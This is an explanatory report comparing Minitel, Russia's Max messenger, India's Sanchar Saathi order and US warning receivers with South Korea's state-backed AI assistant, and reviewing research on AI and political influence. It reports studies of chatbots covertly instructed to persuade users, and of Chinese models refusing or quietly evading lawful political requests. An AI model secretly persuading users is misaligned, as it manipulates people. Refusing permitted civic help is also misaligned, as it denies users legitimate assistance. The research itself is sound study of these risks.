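Huge erotic advertisements in Paris made the trade hard to ignore. One minister rejected calls for censorship by saying that "the postman does not open envelopes". Gérard Longuet, telecommunications minister in the late 1980s, thought it immoral for the state to spend billions on a network that made a few chat companies rich. Both had a point. Reading private messages would have been a serious intrusion, but besides delivering them, the state advertised the network, collected the money and kept a share.

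The government regulated the services instead of banning them. It introduced a code of conduct, different prices for different kinds of service, and a committee to handle disputes over access numbers. Parliament also taxed sex chat. Calls to 3615 fell from 70.6 million in January 1987 to 52 million in November, partly because employers blocked the number. Excluding the directory, chat's share of consumer use fell from about 35% in 1988 to 27% in 1992.

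Separating services by number did not always work. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 36146*, a member of parliament described finding anonymous chat inside a press service on 3616, a number meant mainly for professionals. The ministry replied that it knew of no exemption allowing this. The public seems to have been more relaxed than the politicians, since 89% of respondents in a 1991 poll opposed a ban on pink services.

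### Whether Minitel delayed the internet in France

Minitel gave France a clear lead in buying and selling online. In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something through Minitel, while 800,000 American households bought something through the internet, although the United States had more than four times as many people. Mailland and Driscoll attribute this success to Minitel's combination of a public network and private services, and reject the common view that it was a rigid state system.

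It is less certain that Minitel was worth its cost. In 1989 a government inspector reported that the project was not breaking even. The minister responsible, Paul Quilès, replied that it had added about 5 billion francs to the economy in 1988. He reached this total by adding network income, manufacturers' extra revenue and tax receipts. That overstates the gain, because people and companies would have spent some of that money on something else.

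By the mid-1990s, critics mainly argued that Minitel was holding France back. In August 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that it could hinder newer technology and called for its services to move gradually to the internet. Between 1990 and 1995, the share of homes with a personal computer had risen from 11% to 14.3% in France and from 15% to 25.5% in the United States.

Comparison with other countries weakens this evidence. In 1995 only 14% of Italian homes and 12% of Spanish ones had a computer, although neither country had given terminals to millions of households. Japan, at 15.6%, was only slightly ahead of France. French households were slow to buy computers by American or Danish standards, but not by southern European ones, so Minitel cannot be the whole explanation.

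Even so, Minitel could plausibly have delayed people's move to the internet. Its 17 million users in 1997 averaged about five hours each that year. Even at 184 francs an hour, the OECD's high estimate for consumer services, this cost about 900 francs. Internet access cost at least 55 francs a month plus 15 francs an hour, or about 735 francs a year for the same use. Switching would have saved only 165 francs a year, and the household would first have had to spend about 10,000 francs on a computer and modem. People had good reason to keep the free terminal unless they wanted a computer for other things or wanted something that only the internet offered.

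The head of the service companies' trade association said in 1997 that most of them wanted to keep the Minitel network, especially its payment system, because it gave them time to prepare for competition on the internet. France Télécom alone decided when to upgrade the network, and no rival on Minitel pressed it to do so. Users still had slow pages, a black-and-white screen and no way to save information. Anyone could build new services for Minitel, but France Télécom controlled the standards that limited what those services could do.

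Minitel also helped some people move to the internet. In the early 1990s a programmer, Valentin Lacambre, connected it to Usenet, an international system of discussion groups, and then to the internet. The Kiosk income from this service paid for Altern, which hosted other people's websites for free and grew to 47,000 sites. The number of French websites tripled to 30,000 in one year in the late 1990s, so French organisations were still able to adapt after years of using Minitel. Minitel probably delayed the move for households that were content with it, but the delay seems to have been a matter of years. It followed a decade in which those households could do things online that most people elsewhere could not.

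## Apps and receivers that governments tried to require: Russia, India and the United States

Russia, India and the United States each planned technology that people would get whether they wanted it or not, unlike the Minitel, which French households could return. Russia has made its messaging app, Max, very hard to avoid. India ordered phone makers to preinstall a security app but dropped the requirement within a week. The United States abandoned plans for home receivers that officials could switch on. Each government presented its plan as a safety or convenience measure.

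### How Russia moved people onto Max

VK, a state-controlled technology company, launched the Max app in spring 2025. Since 1 September 2025, Russian law has required sellers to supply new phones and tablets with the app pre-installed. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that the government promised "secure messaging and convenient digital services".

Preinstallation had achieved little before. An older VK messenger had been on the mandatory list since 2023, but it reached only 17.9 million people in July 2025. WhatsApp reached 97.3 million and Telegram 90.8 million, according to figures from the audience research company Mediascope cited in Daily Sabah's *Russia orders state-backed WhatsApp rival pre-installed on phones, tablets*. People mostly choose a messenger because their friends and relatives use it, so finding another one preinstalled on a new phone gives them little reason to switch.

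The authorities therefore required Max for group chats that people could not easily leave. In Moscow, the parents and teachers of more than a million pupils had to use it for school chats from September 2025, and schools in more than 20 other regions had to use it too, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Schools to Move Parent, Teacher Chats to Max App* (2025). The city also ordered apartment-building chats to move to the app. Later legislation required property managers to contact tenants through Max, and the authorities told banks to stop using WhatsApp and Telegram with customers, according to DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026).

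Much of the pressure was informal. In November 2025 the higher education ministry told universities to create Max chats within a week and monitor how many students joined. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reports that when some universities objected, the ministry replied that the law did not oblige anyone to register. Index on Censorship describes spoken instructions at workplaces, backed by threats of reprimands or dismissal. Unwritten orders like these are hard for employees to challenge in court.

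Even so, 68% of Russians told the polling group Russian Field in late 2025 that they did not use Max at all.

The state has since added practical reasons to have the app. Max keeps working during the internet shutdowns that disable other services. Since August 2026 the four main mobile operators have not charged for the data it uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). People increasingly need it for public services, such as enrolling a child in school. In July 2026 a minister announced that hotels would have to use Max to check in guests who arrived without their passports.

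### Blocking the alternatives

Russia blocked the encrypted messenger Signal in August 2024. A year later it began restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, which it accused of withholding information from police in fraud and terrorism cases. It blocked WhatsApp completely in February 2026.

Telegram was harder to ban because the government's supporters relied on it. *Conspiracy Theories Are Eclipsing the Real Dangers of Russia’s Messaging App Max* (Frenkel, 2026) notes that thousands of pro-Kremlin bloggers made money there, and that it was the favourite messenger of Muscovites, whose loyalty the authorities try to keep. Officials hesitated, and by early April they had partly eased the restrictions. DFRLab dates a full shutdown to the same month, although people could still connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides what a user is connecting to.

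Проскура (2026), in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*, gives Mediascope's figures for June 2026. The table compares them with those from the previous July:

| Messenger | Reach in July 2025 | Monthly reach in June 2026 | Average daily reach in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | no figure | 86.2 million | 69 million |
| Telegram | 90.8 million | 75.7 million | 35.4 million |
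| WhatsApp | 97.3 million | 63.5 million | 23.6 million |

WhatsApp had lost only about a third of its audience four months after the ban. But on an average day 80% of Max's monthly users opened it, compared with 47% of Telegram's and 37% of WhatsApp's. Many people seem to have kept the blocked apps for occasional use and moved their everyday messages to Max. Soviet jamming had a similar effect on listening to foreign radio.

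Frenkel argues that the authorities turned to bans after Max's features failed to attract enough people. Alexei Klontsak, a deputy digital minister in the republic of Tatarstan, partly agrees. He said that Max's popularity was clearly a result of the restrictions, but that so many people would not use a really inconvenient app (Петрова, *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров*). It is plausible that the bans pushed people to Max and that the app worked well enough for them to stay.

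By October 2026 more than 90 million people were using Max each day, according to Монахова, in *Ежедневная аудитория MAX превысила 90 млн пользователей*. *Vedomosti* reported that month that the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had put the number of registered users above 130 million. Registrations are a poor measure of use in a country of roughly 145 million people, since they can include second accounts, people abroad and people who signed up only to satisfy an employer. DFRLab cites research that found inflated view counts on Max's public channels, so readership figures there deserve particular caution.

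### What VK and the state can see

The most detailed technical study is InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026). The digital security lab tested the Android version between March and May 2026 and captured data inside the app just before encryption. Max encrypts messages on their way to VK but, unlike WhatsApp, lacks the end-to-end encryption that would prevent the company from reading them. VK also receives each user's whole address book, including the names and numbers of people who have never joined Max.

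VK can switch on functions for a single account, such as transcribing voice messages or collecting more detailed records of activity, without updating the app or showing the user any change. Inspectors therefore cannot establish what Max does on one phone by examining another. This is a serious obstacle to outside auditing, because a company could show inspectors a harmless configuration and give a journalist a different one.

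DFRLab thinks the FSB, Russia's security service, can probably obtain data from Max, because Russian law requires communication services to store user data and give security agencies access. In September 2026 VK expanded its privacy policy to let it process data on people's activity on channels. Leonid Yuldashev, of the digital rights organisation eQualitie, told The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) that Max, unlike Telegram, obeys the rules on passing data to the FSB.

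None of this proves that officials have used a particular function against a particular person, and InterSecLab collected no evidence of such use. It also found that a component for listing every app on a phone was inactive and could not have worked in the version it tested. Frenkel warns that exaggerated rumours can be harmful, because people who think surveillance is total may stop taking precautions.

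The state may soon be able to connect accounts to people more reliably. In November, Москва 24's *MAX планируют подключить к госсистеме контроля мобильных операторов для проверки номеров* (2026) reported a plan to check the phone numbers behind Max accounts by linking the app to the state system that monitors mobile operators.

Max also influences what people read. New users receive a list of 25 recommended channels before they have searched for anything, according to Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils individual* (2026). The list includes state news outlets, officials and pro-war journalists. Users can ignore it, but it presents state media to people who installed Max for school messages.

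### Evasion and the app stores

Some Russians have installed fake copies of Max that display an error message, so they can tell an employer the app does not work. Others, reportedly including officials, keep the real app on a separate phone. These methods help people with some money or technical knowledge more than those who own one cheap phone.

When InterSecLab's researchers tried to reply to a message in Max with a VPN running, the app told them to turn the VPN off and would not let them continue. A person who needs a VPN to read independent news must switch it off to write to a child's teacher, and may forget to switch it on again. Max did not detect a VPN running on the home router instead of the phone, but many users will not know how to set one up.

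Foreign companies have caused the state more trouble than these individual efforts have. Apple removed Max from its App Store in June 2026, citing sanctions, and iPhone users stopped receiving the app's alerts for messages and calls. The digital minister said this affected more than 20 million people, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026). The European Union imposed sanctions on VK in July, and Max disappeared from Google's store within days.

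The removals also exposed a danger of forcing everyone onto one service. The Ukrainian outlet Економічна правда reports that some members of Russia's parliament suggested unblocking Telegram because areas near the front were having more trouble with communications and attack warnings. But Max's audience kept growing. People could still download the app from its own website or other stores, and the main alternatives remained blocked.

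### India's order and its withdrawal

On 28 November 2025, India's Department of Telecommunications gave phone makers 90 days to start preinstalling Sanchar Saathi, a government security app. People can use it to block a stolen phone, report suspected fraud and check which mobile connections are registered in their name. Manufacturers also had to add the app to unsold phones through software updates.

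The government sent the order to companies privately, and the news agency Reuters revealed it on 1 December. Opposition politicians called the order unconstitutional and warned of snooping. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that users could not meaningfully refuse or remove the app, and that a later update could give it new powers. InterSecLab's findings on Max make the concern about updates understandable, but they are not evidence about Sanchar Saathi.

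Jyotiraditya Scindia, the communications minister, responded that people were free to delete the app. But the order required manufacturers to make sure that nobody could disable or restrict the app's functions. Reuters reported that Apple was preparing to tell the government it would not comply.

The government withdrew the requirement on 3 December. It said compulsion was unnecessary because the app had become so popular, with 600,000 new users in one day and 14 million downloads in total. That explanation is weak, because 14 million is little more than 1% of India's billion-plus mobile subscriptions. The political objections and the prospect of a dispute with Apple are more convincing reasons for a reversal that took only two days.

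### American receivers that officials could switch on

In the early 1970s American civil defence officials were planning the Decision Information Distribution System, a network of low-frequency radio stations that would warn of a nuclear attack. Sirens could wake people but not tell them what to do, so the new stations would send a signal that turned on special receivers in homes, then broadcast spoken instructions. The government built a test station, WGU-20, in Maryland.

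A 1971 report for the White House, *Communications for Social Needs*, also proposed home receivers that the government could activate for disaster warnings. William Moorhead, a Democratic congressman who led a House subcommittee on government information, made the proposal public and compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Such a receiver could not report on the household, so it was a much weaker surveillance tool than Max. The objection was that officials could start a broadcast in a home where the family had turned the radio off. Even Soviet wired speakers had a switch that let listeners turn them off. But a warning system that sleeping people cannot hear is of little use in a night attack.

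The administration did not adopt the report's proposal, and the civil defence network never expanded beyond its test station. In 1975 the White House chose the existing weather radio service to carry warnings into homes instead. Americans can buy a weather receiver that switches itself on for an alert, but nobody has to own one. Moorhead's publicity made a mandate politically unattractive, and the cost of a second national network probably also mattered.

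### Why Russia's mandate survived

Publicity helped stop the Indian and American plans because opponents could act on it. Moorhead had a subcommittee, and India's parliament had just begun its winter session when Reuters published its report. Russians have also had access to critical reporting on Max, much of it from journalists in exile. Some members of parliament complained openly that the state was imposing the app, but they could not make the government change course.

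Apple opposed the Indian order and withdrew Max from its Russian store, with different results. iPhones make up a small minority of phones in India, but the government wanted Apple to keep expanding production there. Russia had much less to lose from a dispute with Apple, since Western sanctions had already damaged its relations with foreign technology companies.

Cost was a greater obstacle for receivers than it is for apps. Requiring receivers in American homes would have meant building new transmitters and millions of new devices, and many poorer Germans could not afford even the cheap People's Receiver. Once an app exists, adding it to another phone costs almost nothing. A modern government can therefore require one without asking parliament for much money, which gives legislators one fewer occasion to examine the mandate.

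Russia's power to block rival messengers probably affected Max's usage the most, because the older VK app had remained unpopular despite two years of compulsory preinstallation. India's case can't test this, because Sanchar Saathi was a security tool and didn't compete with popular messengers.

The three plans were also at different stages when opposition grew. The American receivers existed mostly as plans, and India's order had not yet taken effect, so no household depended on either. Max already carried messages from schools and landlords when Russia blocked WhatsApp. To make Max optional again, a government would have to restore the other messengers and give people another way to do everything they now do through the app.

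## How an assistant could affect information, dissent and trust

South Korea's AI for All is like Minitel in who supplies the content and like Max in what information the provider gets back. The table compares it with the historical cases.

| Case | Who pays for and installs it? | Who decides what it carries? | What does it cost to use something else? | What flows back to the provider? | What else do people need it for? |
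|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet wired speaker | The state builds the network and households buy a cheap speaker | The Communist Party, through Moscow and the local exchange | The price of a tunable radio, and patience with jamming | Letters | Work notices and local announcements |
| People's Receiver in Nazi Germany | The household, often in instalments | The government | A turn of the dial, with a risk of prison from 1939 | Nothing through the set, though informers report listeners | Very little |
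| Loudspeakers in Maoist China | Local budgets, later the national budget | The Party, down to the village broadcaster | The price of a radio | Nothing through the wires | Working hours, meetings and weather warnings |
| North Korean speaker | The state puts it in new homes, and households without a working one have had to pay | The state | A smuggled or altered device and a risk of severe punishment | Nothing through the speaker, though inspectors check that it works | Official instructions and local notices |
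| BBC | The household buys the set and pays a licence fee | The BBC, under a charter that ministers draft | Nothing extra today, but in 1926 there was no other station | Letters, complaints and surveys | Very little |
| German public broadcasters since 1945 | The household, through a fee | The broadcasters, under councils on which politicians now hold at most a third of the seats | Nothing beyond the fee | Letters, complaints and surveys | Very little |
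| Public media in Hungary after 2010 and Poland after 2015 | Mostly the state budget | Managers close to the ruling party | A change of channel, though many private Hungarian outlets carried the same message | Letters, complaints and surveys | Very little |
| Minitel | The state telephone company lends the terminal and users pay by the minute | Newspapers, banks and other service owners | About 10,000 francs for a computer and modem | Call times to the telephone company, and messages to the services | The telephone directory and some official tasks |
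| Max in Russia | Sellers install it on new phones | Users and channel owners, while VK recommends channels | A VPN to reach blocked rivals | Messages and address books, which VK can read | School chats, landlords and some public services |
| AI for All in South Korea | The state funds computing power, and people use their own devices | Three groups of companies, within state rules on the origin of the models | Nothing for free rivals, though users might lose a refund or coupon | Every question, with no settled rule on official access | Nothing essential yet, but agencies plan 46 public AI services |

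A household that had only a wired speaker could not hear what the Soviet, Chinese or North Korean government left out of its broadcasts. South Koreans can open ChatGPT on the same phone as AI for All, so their government could not hide a story by keeping it out of the assistant. An assistant could still influence which answers people accept without looking further, which questions they are willing to ask and how much they trust the replies. Researchers have tested parts of this on commercial and purpose-built chatbots, so applying their results to a government's assistant takes some inference.

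### State media in the training data

A government can influence even an assistant it has no connection with, because state media publish a lot of free text that ends up in training data. In one of six connected studies, Waight and colleagues gave an open model extra training that made it more favourable to China's government.

The researchers first looked for state text in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with two sets of articles: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12%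 of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the text.

Companies rarely reveal what is in their training data, so the researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

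The extra-training experiment used Llama 2, a model with little Chinese text in its original data. Separate copies were trained on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or general Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. This comparison matters because Chinese text might favour China's government for reasons unrelated to state scripts. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and a copy trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes, while the answer from a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles was that China was a democracy.

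Commercial models showed a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the question was not about China. Across 37 countries, each with at least 70% of its language's speakers, models tended to give more favourable answers in that language where the press was less free. This last result is a correlation, and these countries differ in many other ways. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Waight and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on the newest models available at publication.

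Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked for state media from the rest of the world. They extracted 118 million articles from two large training collections, counting independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. State media made up less than 1% of English pages but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. A high share does not always mean propaganda, since independent broadcasters supplied all the state media in Norwegian Nynorsk, where the share was 7.7%. The Chinese share was only 0.2%, compared with 1.64% in CulturaX, probably because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites; 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%.

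Among English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled rather than independent outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels newly counted the American government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Much of the increase came in 2024, when independent publishers began protecting their work by blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. This left controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining pages.

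The Soviet state had to build a network to get its programmes into homes, but text that a government publishes today can reach people through foreign-built assistants, with no label showing its source. Requiring domestic models, as South Korea does, would reduce this influence only if those models learn from text with a wider range of views.

### Official sources and refusals

Li and colleagues also tested how searching state media affects a model's answers. They asked four models 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in English and in the languages of the countries involved. The models answered from memory, after searching Wikipedia or after searching state media.

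When a model searched only media from the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English articles, which governments write largely for foreigners. Searching media from all the rival claimants made answers more consistent across languages but reduced their agreement with Wikipedia. The researchers used agreement with Wikipedia to measure accuracy, which gives searches of Wikipedia an advantage, and the models date from 2024. The finding that a government's sources favour its own claims does not depend on Wikipedia, and it is directly relevant to an assistant that searches only official pages. AI for All will probably face questions about disputed territory, since South Korea and Japan both claim the islets that Koreans call Dokdo.

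An assistant can also refuse to help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four models from Chinese companies refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those in an invented place. One of the four, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

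The Chinese models refused about 60% of requests for help with organising others, compared with 33% of requests for help with only expressing an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% of requests to organise and 24% of requests to express an opinion. Earlier research found that Chinese censors similarly left much criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

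The models went further than those censors by refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet when the researchers asked for a label instead of help, three of the models correctly classed such criticism as not organising anyone 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may forbid too much because allowing the wrong answer could get them into trouble with regulators. Soviet broadcasters had a similar reason to choose dull programmes.

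The study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their data and training. American models also refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere.

Refusals are also harder to notice in some languages. When the researchers repeated the requests in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. These answers might send the user to an official channel or offer only vague advice. A person who gets an evasive answer in private may not realise that the assistant could have said more, whereas people who heard the same loudspeaker broadcast could agree that it had left out a strike.

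### Mistakes in the news

An assistant can misinform people without favouring anyone. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant problems with sourcing were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

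The assistants did worst on fast-moving or disputed subjects. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator had a significant fault, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Political questions are therefore likely to be among the hardest for a general-purpose assistant.

The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them and use their work, so they had an interest in finding faults. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which most users would not do. The test took place in May and June 2025, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% since its previous study.

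### Persuasion in a conversation

People seem to find an argument more persuasive in a conversation than in a fixed text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain that covered 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking to one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Others read a 200-word message written by a model. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than its message did, a difference of about three percentage points. For GPT-4.5, the conversation changed them 52% more, or about three and a half points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

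The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was 27% more effective than simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point, so a state would gain little persuasive power from keeping a file on each citizen. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

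Political campaigns could use such conversations too. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, a model argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and moved Americans' preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. But Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People using an assistant to plan a holiday have not agreed to a political argument.

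Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

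| Estimated effect | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| The same change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in support is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to create more openings, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

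Rarity is only part of the explanation. The secret instruction raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on them was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A brief remark in a conversation about something else seems much weaker than a sustained argument. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media, a chatbot told to present it favourably changed attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations.

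German radio could bring politics to listeners who had tuned in only for music, whereas an assistant can usually raise politics only when a conversation gives it an opening. A government's assistant might get more openings than most, because people would ask it about benefits and taxes. But participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded than others, so this advantage may be small. A state could also send unrequested news summaries through an assistant, which would make the assistant more like a broadcaster.

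The experiment does not rule out larger effects. It covered one policy, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. People had used the chatbot for only a month when the covert argument began. Even a small average effect could decide an election as close as Poland's in 2020.

### Whether people leave a default

Search engines offer some of the best evidence on defaults. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American computer users, nearly all of whom mainly used Google, for *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. When the researchers made some of them choose a search engine, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing. This suggests that making people choose rarely changes what they use when they already have a favourite.

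Changing the default had a much larger effect. The researchers offered other Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, after which they could switch back, and 81% accepted. Of those who accepted, 66% were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months. Among people who kept it, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered.

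Some people also stayed when the default got worse. The researchers paid Google users to try Bing and, for one group of them, reversed the order of Bing's results. People noticed the lower quality, but Bing's share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

These results are a better guide to AI for All than the failure of Russia's older preinstalled messenger, because a person can change assistants without persuading friends to switch too. An assistant inside KakaoTalk could therefore gain many users just by being there, and keep some of them even if ChatGPT were better. Assistants may be harder to leave than search engines if they store past conversations and preferences.

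The comparison is limited because the experiment covered only desktop computers and its participants were people who take online surveys for money. Also, most South Koreans who use generative AI will already have a favourite assistant when AI for All opens. The default will probably matter most for people who have never used an assistant, including the older people SK Telecom hopes to reach by telephone.

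### What a provider learns from questions

People ask assistants about things they might not tell anyone else, such as a debt or an illness, and they may ask about politics in the same conversation without meaning to send the government a message. Soviet listeners, by contrast, chose what to put in their letters, and a government can't learn from a loudspeaker what a family thinks of the broadcast.

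Political questions are a small share of what people ask, but a large service would still receive many of them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If the same share applied to a service with 18.4 million users who each asked four questions a day, it would receive about 370,000 questions about elections or voting every day. If officials could read them, they would learn what worried people much faster than from letters or a monthly survey.

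Seeing what people criticize could make a government more responsive. Liu and colleagues note that authoritarian governments often tolerate some criticism because it reveals corruption and failed policies. They argue that a government loses this information if the model refuses to help with criticism, but that is true only if nobody keeps the refused requests. The provider receives each request before the model refuses it, so the provider could suppress the criticism and still record who made it.

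### Self-censorship and control of services

People who expect the government to read their questions may decide not to ask them. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Nine worried that the government might gain access to such conversations, including ones about abortion, which is illegal in some American states. Others did not consider the subject especially risky.

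These interviews show that some users think about government monitoring, but not how often it stops people from asking questions. The women were already using chatbots, so the study would have missed anyone too frightened to try one. Researchers could test this better by giving similar people the same assistant, telling only some of them that officials could read the conversations, and comparing what they asked. Until someone runs such a test on a government's assistant, researchers can only guess how large the effect is.

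The ability to switch should limit the harm. A South Korean who does not trust AI for All with a question about a protest can ask another assistant, as long as the alternatives remain legal and affordable. Russians who need Max for school messages have less freedom to switch.

Linking an assistant to government services could make people more cautious about what they say to it, even if officials never misuse their conversations. SK Telecom's assistant is due to check users' identities so that they can obtain official certificates. If the company stored political questions under the same identity, a person waiting for a benefit might reasonably avoid criticising the ministry that pays it. Nothing suggests that South Korea plans to punish critics by withholding benefits. But users cannot see what happens to their conversations, so a promise not to do this may not reassure them.

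Assistants are less suited than loudspeakers to mobilising a whole population. When a Chinese village broadcaster announced a campaign or criticised someone, everyone knew that the neighbours had heard it too. An assistant's private answers do not create this shared knowledge. This also makes assistants less useful to a protest movement, because people are more willing to join a protest when they expect others to come. Students could organise a strike on Minitel because its chat services connected them to one another.

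### Help with claims and criticism

An assistant could also help people deal with the state by explaining rules in plain language, finding the right office and helping them write appeals or complaints, at any hour and without embarrassment. This would matter most to people who cannot afford a lawyer or who find official letters hard to understand. It would not have helped the residents of Tarusa, who could already complain about their loudspeaker but whose officials would not listen.

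Liu and colleagues' results show that models can help with political activity. American models refused none of the requests set in a foreign democracy, including requests to organise people against the government. Even the Chinese models did not refuse most of them. Whether a government's assistant helps that government's critics will therefore depend largely on the rules its operator sets.

Assistants can also challenge politicians' claims. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked ChatGPT to correct Americans who held one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that "Buy American" policies make the country richer. After a short conversation, 34% of people who had not been warned about bias abandoned their original view. A government's assistant could likewise change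 people's minds about the government's own claims, if its operator allowed it.

These experiments measure answers and opinions, not whether anyone won an appeal or got an official to change a decision. An assistant could plausibly help claimants, but this still needs testing. Researchers could compare the outcomes of similar claims made with and without an assistant's help.

### Whether useful services make political answers more credible

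If an assistant helps someone renew a passport, that person might also believe what it says about the government. The experiment by Velez and colleagues provides a little evidence on this. During the first four weeks, before any covert persuasion, people used the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, while their trust in AI in general rose by less.

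It is less clear whether this trust made them easier to persuade. The covert argument had an estimated effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who had trusted the chatbot and 0.021 on those who had not, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The chatbot also did not carry a government's name, and none of its tasks involved a pension or a tax bill.

People seem able to judge parts of a service separately. Many Soviet listeners loved radio plays while distrusting the news, and Britons can enjoy the BBC's dramas without believing its journalists. An assistant may make this harder, because the same voice answers questions about what the tax rate is and whether the tax is fair. No one appears to have tested whether people judge the two kinds of answer separately.

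### Whether one distortion spoils the rest

DiGiuseppe and Robison mainly tested what happens when people hear that an assistant is biased. Some of their 2,144 participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data slanted towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, the conversation reduced people's agreement with their mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, or 28% less. People who read this warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. The warning also slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general.

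*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also tested warnings. Participants read either a general warning or no warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views. One of the paper's studies added information about the model's particular motives. As the title indicates, the short intervention offered some protection.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a warning that accused ChatGPT of distortion without proving it made people less willing to accept its corrections, even though ChatGPT had instructions to remain truthful. Opponents could damage confidence in an impartial government assistant in the same way. Supporters of the governing party and the opposition may also react differently to the assistant, because people know which party runs the ministry that pays for it. These reactions could reverse after a change of government.

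People may notice that a chatbot is slanted without being told. In the eight-week experiment, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than others to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they reported trusting it about as much as other users did, and they sent about as many messages.

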